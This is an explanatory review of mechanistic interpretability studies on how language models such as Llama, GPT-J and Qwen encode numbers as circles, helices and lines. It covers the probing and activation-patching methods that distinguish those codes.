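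### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva looked for digits in the activations by training a circular probe for each decimal place. Each probe projects the activation onto two directions and reads the digit from the angle. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

The probes read every digit correctly for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Unlike Llama 3, Mistral gives each digit its own token. In other bases, accuracy was much lower, typically at most 20%. Bases 9 and 11 need about as many digits as base 10, so the number of digits doesn't explain the gap. A probe that put the whole number on one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a small error gives the wrong number.

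A plain number line would fail this test for the units digit, because a linear map can't turn a line into a ring. A code with a separate direction for each digit value would pass, but Levy and Geva's plots help distinguish it from a circle. When they averaged Llama's layer 5 activations by tens digit, the ten means formed a circular pattern along the first two principal axes. The evidence for the hundreds digit is weaker. In layer 2, the numbers from 0 to 999 form only a half circle, which an open, curved number line could also produce.

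They then tested whether Llama uses the circles. While the model processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the activation along one digit's two probe directions. This half turn should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so applying it to the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave the exact target in 10 to 15% of cases. About half of its answers were close to the target, for instance with the changed digit off by one. A similar intervention based on a number line succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

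Levy and Geva had to enlarge the reversed component 19-fold, which they assumed was because the activation holds other copies of the number. A separate parity axis could be one such copy. Adding 5 changes an odd number to an even one and vice versa, but the intervention doesn't target that axis, and the old parity would make the target's neighbours more likely outputs. However, this could explain near misses only for the units digit, and the results for the tens digit were similar.

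### A line with four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one shape to the whole number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations after the first layer had Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Their first principal component was nearly linear from 0 to 99 but jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region.

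The peak at period 2 vanished when the analysis covered 361 numbers instead of 360. This is probably a quirk of the measurement, because a Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no frequency that matches period 2 exactly.

GPT-J's cosine matrix for 0 to 99 also repeats with a period of 10. A simplified code shows why. Suppose a number has equally strong components at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine between two numbers is then the average of four cosines:

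- 0.28 for numbers 1 apart
- −0.01 for numbers 5 apart
- 0.95 for numbers 10 apart

The matrix has a bright stripe at every tenth diagonal, which a number line can't produce.

The full fit is the helix defined earlier, with one line and circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression to find the direction and strength of each of the nine functions. To test the fit, they changed the first number in a problem, replaced GPT-J's activation at that number with the fitted vector for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The table gives the largest rise in any layer, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the original number's real activation.

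| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 73% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The polynomial uses the powers of a from 1 to 9, so it can follow a straight or gently curved number line. For sums and differences, it recovers less than half of the effect. The helix does better than the top nine principal components, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect, so nine functions are not flexible enough to fit just any arrangement.

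The circles alone do almost as well as the helix, but they also encode a number's rough size, because the circle of period 100 turns only once between 0 and 99. Over that range, its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with a straight line, and the directions fitted to the two also overlap, so the fit can't cleanly separate a number line from the period-100 circle.

On one of the other tasks, division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix. A quotient depends mainly on a number's size, which may be why a smooth curve can match the helix there. The principal components do better than both, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's numbers probably have additional structure that matters outside addition.

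### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add using the Clock algorithm, which small transformers use for modular addition. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, patching in a nine-function helix for a + b restored the answer better than patching in 27 principal components.

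They did not find the step that multiplies the sines and cosines of a and b, which a rotation requires. The helix for a + b worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may use a modified method.

GPT-J's errors fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits summed to more than 10, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause. Numbers 10 apart have the same position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the slow circle can separate them. A small error in reading those would make the answer wrong by exactly 10.

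A number line alone would be too imprecise for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so the 0.3% that the line doesn't explain leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, but a sum rounds to the correct whole number only if its error is below 0.5.

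### Months that become numbers

Language models also place the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with them. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. The study also covers weekdays, hours and plain sums.

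They first searched for small subspaces where swapping coordinates between two prompts swaps the starting month, the offset or the answer. At the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the offset with more than 95% success. Just after that block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. But circular probes could not reliably find the answer's position on the month circle until layers 22 to 25.

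They also patched activations between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. At layer 18, these patches worked about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, a patch from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers shifted by 100 as matches, these patches gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and they never raised the probability of a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, 63% of patches produced the correct sum, so many of its errors arise when it converts the sum back to a month.

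This affects how researchers should group the activations. The sums 2 and 14 both give February but have different positions on the circles of periods 5 and 10. Sorting a cosine matrix at layer 18 by answer month would therefore mix their two directions, just as sorting by answer digit mixed the two pentagons in Kruthoff's network.

### Steering the sum

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the mechanism as several small additions in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model computes 0 + 0 = 0 on the circle of period 2, 1 + 3 = 4 on the circle of period 5, and 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps around to 4, on the circle of period 10. Circles with larger periods help distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

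To test whether the circles affect the answer, Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on plain sums and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes on the other tasks to move the activation to a new position on every relevant circle. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June. In all the tasks, the model's output probabilities shifted towards the intended answers. Directions learned from sums can therefore control months, weekdays and hours, which a code specific to months would not explain.

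The steering worked only with circles ten times their normal size, so Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The experiment shows that later layers can read the circles at that strength, but not that the circles alone determine the answer at their normal size.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the answer subspace for addition. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. When only these 28 were active in that block, accuracy was 86%. The neurons form separate groups, one for each period, and the groups write in perpendicular directions.

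Two of the neurons handle parity. Their contributions to the residual stream point in opposite directions because one of them always has a negative activation, even though their output weights have a cosine of 0.997 within the answer subspace. Comparing the weights alone would wrongly suggest that the neurons do the same job. When Feucht and colleagues removed both, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

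The neurons may also supply the multiplication missing from the account of GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies two readings of the activation. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting value and the other from the offset, giving the kind of product a rotation needs. On plain sums, both readings respond to both numbers, so the match is less clear. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

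### The same periods in many models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found these periods in GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition. They concluded that attention blocks mainly compute remainders while MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute most of the calculation in GPT-J to the MLP blocks, so the roles of the two block types may differ between models.

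When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from scratch, it showed no sign of the short periods and was less accurate. When they started with number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached perfect test accuracy. These results agree with those for addition models with one token per number, whose training did not favor learning the last digit separately. Pretrained models seem to learn it from text.

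However, a Fourier peak alone is weak evidence of that learning. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. When the study replaced each number in the training text with a random draw from the same overall frequencies, the embeddings kept their peaks, but linear probes could no longer read remainders from them. When it instead moved whole sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29 (chance is 0). A readable digit code therefore depends partly on which numbers appear with which words.

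In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They calculated the cosine between every pair of numbers in each model, then correlated these cosines across models. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for random tokens, and all eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies.

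They also trained probes made of sine and cosine waves on word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, with the original numbers replaced by random ones. In most layers and models, the probes identified over 90% of numbers not seen in training. Probes trained on this text also worked on bare sums, while probes trained only on sums transferred less well to text. The periodic code is not limited to arithmetic prompts, but the probes decode a number only where it appears in the text and don't show whether the model uses the waves.

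### Clusters from shared digits

Numbers can also resemble each other because they share digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because the two distances explain some of the same variation.

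Writing each number in the prompt as str(…), which marks text in programming, raised the share explained by edit distance to 31%, while writing it as int(…), which marks an integer, lowered the share to 16%. The influence of spelling can also cause practical errors. In one test, the models had to choose whether a test tube with 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to 785. On three-digit questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with the similar spelling 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

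Similarity ratings are not cosines, so Marjieh and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the logarithmic distance between the two numbers in a prompt. The probe's output correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the second correlation must arise because the two distances are themselves correlated.

A toy code shows how shared digits would affect a cosine matrix. Suppose a model stores each number from 00 to 99 as the sum of two vectors of length 1, one for the tens digit and one for the units digit. All 20 digit vectors are perpendicular to each other, so the code contains no order, size or circle. The cosine between two different numbers is 0.5 if they have the same digit in one place and 0 otherwise.

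The matrix nevertheless has ten blocks along its diagonal, one for each decade. Different numbers within a decade have a cosine of 0.5, while numbers from different decades average 0.05. The blocks look like clusters by size, but 49 and 50 have a cosine of 0, and 40 is as similar to 90 as to 50. The matrix also has stripes at every tenth diagonal, as in the helix, because numbers ten apart, such as 40 and 50, share a final digit. The Fourier spectrum has peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2, and also at 10/3 and 2.5.

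Averaging the activations by one digit helps distinguish this code from a circle. In the toy code, the centred means for the ten digits form a simplex, so their cosine matrix is flat off the diagonal, not striped as it would be for a circle. The circular pattern that Levy and Geva found for the tens digit therefore counts against a pure spelling code. So does their finding that probes trained only on numerals correctly decoded up to 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty", although "twenty-two" and "22" share no characters.

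## Telling a structured code from a scalar readout

The shape of a model's number vectors doesn't determine which part of that shape the model uses. A network could place the ten digits on a circle and still compare two of them by reading a single coordinate. Measuring angles and dimensions can reveal the shape, but finding out which part the model uses requires changing the activations and observing the output. Reading the digits accurately with a linear probe establishes neither the shape nor how the model uses it.

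### Why a linear probe can read shuffled digits

Suppose the mean vectors for the digits 0, 1 and 2 are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c outputs c, c + w₁ and c + w₂ for these vectors. With c = 0 and weights (1, 2), it outputs the correct digits. If the labels are shuffled to 2, 0 and 1, the probe still fits them perfectly, with c = 2 and weights (−2, −1). It can fit any three labels exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the vectors are in numerical order.

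The same is true of ten digits. Let the ten mean vectors be the rows of a matrix M, and let y be a list of ten labels. If the rows are linearly independent, Mw = y has a solution w for every y. Measured means with hundreds of entries are almost always linearly independent, because sampling errors push them off any line or plane they would otherwise share. So even if the true means lie on a perfect number line, a probe can fit shuffled labels to the measured means. It does this by amplifying the sampling errors, however, so it fails on new activations. If each digit has its own direction, the probe also predicts the shuffled labels on new activations.

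In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this kind of memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to recover it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The equivalent control for digits randomly reassigns their ten labels. A linear probe should be unable to learn the reassigned labels from a number line, but able to learn them from a code with a separate direction for each digit.

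A control that shuffles labels between inputs is easier to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on label sequences taken from other inputs. On a parity task, their accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This shuffle breaks every connection between an activation and its label, so a probe on any digit code would beat it.

A more direct remedy is to test the probe on digits left out of the fit. If the digits lie on a number line, a probe fitted to 0 to 8 predicts 9 correctly. If each digit has its own perpendicular direction, the vector for 9 has no component along the directions the probe has learned, so the least-squares fit with the smallest weights predicts the average of the other labels, which is 4. If the digits lie on a circle of period 10, the prediction for 9 is also 4.

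The choice of held-out digits matters. If the researcher holds out 4 and 5 from the code with separate directions, the prediction for both is 4.5, which looks like a success. Holding out each digit in turn, including 0 and 9, is better. Even then, accurate predictions show only that some direction orders the digits. A helix would also pass the test because it has a linear component, so passing can't show that the code is only a line.

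### The geometric tests in order

Five tests can distinguish a scalar code from a structured one. A line, a circle and a pentagonal prism, each encoding the digits 0 to 9, show where each test is conclusive. Each code has an offset of length 10 perpendicular to the digits' own components, whose average squared length is 8.25. The line stores the digit n at n − 4.5, the circle has a period of 10, and the prism splits its squared length equally between a parity axis and a circle of period 5.

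| Measurement | Line | Circle | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosines between different digits | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Centred cosines | Two blocks, 1 within and −1 between | Stripes, −1 for digits 5 apart | Stripes, −0.90 for digits 3 apart |
| Effective dimensions | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Angle from 0 to 5 plus angle from 5 to 9 | 48.5° | 62.5° | 35.7° |
| Angle from 0 to 9 | 48.5° | 9.8° | 26.2° |
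| Variation along the best single direction | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Variation explained by an evenly spaced line | 100% | 32% | 6% |

The raw cosines in the example are all high because the offset dominates them, so it helps to compare them with the centred cosines. After centring, 0, 3 and 7 on the circle all have negative cosines with one another, which is enough to identify the circle as a structured code. The prism is harder to recognise because a noisy version of its matrix could be mistaken for that of a plain parity axis. The line's two blocks could also come from a code that stores only "small" or "large".

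**Count the dimensions of the group means.** Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses the participation ratio, a standard measure of how many directions a set of vectors uses:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. The result for the prism is 2.67 instead of 3 because its parity axis carries more variance than either of the other two. It still rules out a parity axis alone, which would give 1.

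Sampling noise raises the dimension count, since ten noisy means can spread over nine dimensions. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) address this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and keeping only the axes whose spread exceeds the 99th percentile of the shuffled results. Researchers should also count dimensions before scaling the vectors to length 1, because the scaling would turn a line into an arc.

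**One test is whether the angles add up.** The raw angles add up on the line but not on the circle or the prism. A short arc would also pass, and noise causes small failures on a true number line. If each mean in the example has an error of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, the angles from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 9 add up to 50.7 degrees, but the angle from 0 to 9 is 48.9 degrees.

**One test is to fit the best scalar code and examine what remains.** The best fit uses the first principal axis of the centred means and allows any spacing along it. For the line, the coordinates rise from −4.5 to 4.5 in even steps and nothing remains. These coordinates rule out a code with two categories, which would have only two. For the prism, the best axis separates even digits from odd ones, and a circle of period 5 remains. For the circle, every axis in the plane fits equally well and leaves half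 of the variation.

A small remainder can still contain a useful code. If a line with steps of 1 also carries a circle of radius 0.5, the participation ratio is 1.04 and one direction explains 98% of the variation, but a network could use the circle to identify the last digit. Calculating the remainder separately on two halves of the problems helps distinguish a real circle from noise, because only a real circle will appear in both.

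To rule out other explanations in language models, researchers need comparisons that hold length, shared digits and frequency in text constant. In arithmetic models, the main difficulty is that the quantities depend on one another. Suppose a network adding two digits a and b has stored a on a number line and has not calculated the carry. Among all 100 problems, the average of a is 6.33 when there is a carry and 3.00 when there is none. Sorting the activations by carry therefore gives two different means, and a probe will predict the carry better than chance. The difference disappears if the researcher compares only problems with the same a.

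### Patterns that belong to another quantity

Kumar and colleagues tested for this problem in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded activations at the equals sign of addition and multiplication problems, at five layers per model, and grouped them by each of 108 quantities and combinations of quantities. The group means differed by more than chance would predict in 89% of the 1,620 cases, counting each grouping at each layer of each model as one case.

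They then fitted six shapes to the activations, including a line, a circle and a torus (the product of two circles). In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was a torus or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value. The six shapes did not include a scalar code with freely chosen spacing. A ribbon with a long period is also a flexible smooth curve, so some of these results may reflect curvature rather than a repeating digit code.

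Kumar and colleagues tested whether a shape belonged to the quantity itself by removing the directions associated with related quantities and fitting the shapes again. For example, 23 × 17 ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the answer's last digit could come from the product 21. They classified 81% of the 1,330 shapes they tested as inherited from related quantities, including every shape they found for the last digit of the answer in multiplication. This figure is probably too high, because a shape counted as inherited unless the evidence for it increased after the removal, even if it survived in a weaker form.

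They also removed each shape's directions from the activations and measured the effect on the score of the correct answer. For 41% of the shapes that belonged to their own quantity and 42% of the inherited ones, this changed the score by at least 0.5 logits (the units of the model's output scores) more than removing random directions did. Knowing a shape's source therefore did not help predict whether the model used it. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all the study's tests.

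A control model can reveal the same gap between information that is present and information that a model uses. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that reason with a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. Earlier work had decoded intermediate results from these vectors in a model called CODI and concluded that the model used them as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues trained a control that used fixed, learned tokens in place of these vectors and never fed its own vectors back in. Correct intermediate results could be decoded from the control more often than from CODI, although the control solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems and CODI solved 41.8%.

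Removing the reasoning vectors lowered CODI's accuracy to 25.6%, so these vectors do affect its answers. But in another model, trained with the curriculum stages mixed up, removing them raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. Decoded results had shown a similar pattern in both models, so the pattern alone could not predict whether the vectors would help.

### Interventions that separate a line from a curve

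The simplest intervention patches a single direction and compares the effect with that of a larger subspace. If the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

x′ = x + PPᵀ(x_source − x),

where x_source comes from a run with a different number. With one column, the patch changes only one coordinate. If that changes the output as much as patching the whole plane or the whole state, the network probably uses a scalar readout.

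Patching a single direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain this in *Whose Effect Is It?* with a two-dimensional example. In it, changing the input moves the state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either coordinate. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The extra effect comes from the second coordinate, which the change in input did not affect.

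Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS in six small language models. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input reached. When they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared. They therefore recommend reporting the whole-state effect alongside the effect of every learned direction.

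*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more misleading case. A toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs the third value plus twice the second. For x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The patch therefore produces the correct output for x = 5, even though the first value never affects the output and the second is 0 for every input. To detect this problem, the paper recommends removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and repeating the patch. In the toy network, this leaves only the second coordinate, and patching it has no effect.

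A second kind of intervention moves an activation gradually from one value to another. Suppose a researcher starts at the digit 2 and moves halfway to 8 in a straight line, and the network decodes the result as the nearest digit. On a number line, the result is 5. On a circle of period 10, the midpoint is closest to 0, because 2 and 8 are each two steps from 0. On the pentagonal prism, 2 and 8 are neighbouring corners of the same pentagon, so the midpoint is equally close to both. Moving along the circle instead would pass through 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in order.

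*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared the fitted curve and the straight path on questions about weekdays. Along the curve, the model's probabilities moved through adjacent days in order, while on the straight path they jumped between non-adjacent days. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shifted the mean of a model's numerical predictions from 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight path, at 500, the predictions were spread much too widely, but moving along the curve kept the spread almost constant.

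These results suggest that the shape of the curve matters for the outputs in these tasks. They are weaker evidence that the network computes by moving activations around the curve, because the straight path also takes activations into regions they don't normally occupy. The opposite result would be easier to interpret, because if a straight path through a curved set of activations gives every value in order, the network is probably reading one coordinate.

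A researcher can also test for the two codes by shifting the value by a known amount. On a number line, the vector that turns 0 into 1 also turns 5 into 6. On a circle of period 10, adding that vector to 5 gives a point about 154 degrees around the circle, which is closest to 4. Rotating the activation by 36 degrees instead would give 6. The experiment should cover several starting digits and shift sizes, because a single success could come from either code, and include random shifts of the same length as a control.

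### A model that compares numbers along a line

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) applied several of these interventions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 28 layers. They gave it one example to fix the format, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12," and then asked it for the larger of two numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

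Hindupur and colleagues recorded activations for 1,000 random pairs of numbers and their reversals. At layer 13, the activations at the first number formed a curve when plotted along the first and third principal axes. But they also found a single direction, u, along which the coordinate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. They found u with DAS, using 128 examples, and tested it on 400 others.

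In one test, Hindupur and colleagues gave the model the numbers 12 and 61, for which it normally outputs 61. They then patched u at the first number, using the activation from a run with 99 and 61, and the model output 12. It treated the first number as the larger one but copied the 12 in the input rather than 99. A patch counted as successful if it produced this kind of answer.

They then traced how the two numbers come together. In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. There, the model stores the two sizes along nearly perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, whose cosine is −0.08. The activation in the plane they share is approximately

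x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ determine how their values are spaced. A straight boundary in this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. When Hindupur and colleagues set the two coordinates to the averages for chosen numbers, the model's answers changed as this boundary predicts.

The table gives the success rates for changes to the first and the second number. In the main figures, a change counts as a success if the first digit is correct, while in the bracketed figures the whole number must be correct.

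| What they patched | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at that number, after layer 13 | 7.2% (0.3%) | 98.0% (11.5%) |
| One direction at that number, after layer 13 (u or v₂) | 94.0% (94.0%) | 79.0% (78.5%) |
| v₁ in the output of the copying head | 46.0% (46.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| v₁ just before the layer 14 MLP block | 71.0% (71.0%) | not tested |
| v₁ and v₂ separately | 67.5% (67.5%) | 88.5% (88.0%) |
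| The shared plane | 81.0% (81.0%) | 94.8% (94.0%) |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% (82.5%) | 98.5% (11.5%) |
| One comparison direction, after layer 15 | 100% (100%) | 65.5% (65.0%) |

The success rate for u, apparently the strongest result, was 94.0%, but patching the whole state at the same place succeeded in only 7.2% of cases. Hindupur and colleagues trained u to produce the desired answer, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's warning applies, and part of u's effect may come from the training method. Success rates can also exaggerate the difference, because a patch that moves the scores almost far enough to change the answer still counts as a failure. Comparing the score changes themselves would be fairer.

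The evidence from v₂ and the shared plane is more convincing. The direction v₂ is the first principal axis and was not trained to change the answer, but it achieved 79.0%, compared with 98.0% for the whole state. After layer 14, the plane came within four percentage points of the whole state for changes to either number. The plane has only one direction per number, so the comparison can work without the rest of the curve.

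Twelve MLP neurons then carry out much of the comparison. Six in layer 14 each respond to a limited range of number pairs, such as pairs that are close together, and some of these neurons also compare the two numbers within that range. Six in layer 15 combine these results and indicate which number is larger over the whole range. When Hindupur and colleagues held all twelve neurons at their unpatched values, patching the plane had much less effect. The readout of each number is therefore scalar, but the comparison is not a simple subtraction followed by a threshold.

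A similar mechanism appeared when the model chose the largest of three numbers. The model added the three sizes along separate directions and recorded, at the second and third numbers, whether each was the largest so far. Patches rarely changed the final answer in this task, so the evidence comes from shifts in the model's scores.

Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to quantities with a natural order and acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts. They claim only that intervening on these directions is enough to change the answer. The model could compute the same answer in other ways, so removing the directions might have little effect.

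Within those limits, the study shows that a structured shape can coexist with a scalar readout. The bracketed figures suggest that the model uses different parts of the same activation for different purposes. In one test, the model saw 55 and 33, and the researchers replaced the whole state at the second number with the state from a run where that number was 70. The model answered 30, taking the first digit from 33 and the last from 70. This patch transferred the last digit as well as the size, whereas patching the plane usually left the answer's digits unchanged.

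It is less clear whether one coordinate is enough for close comparisons, because the competing numbers in every patching test were more than 10 apart and had different first digits. A rough logarithmic scale can distinguish 61 from 99, but 61 and 62 are much closer on it, and the model may need its digit code to tell them apart. Repeating the patches on pairs with the same first digit would test this.
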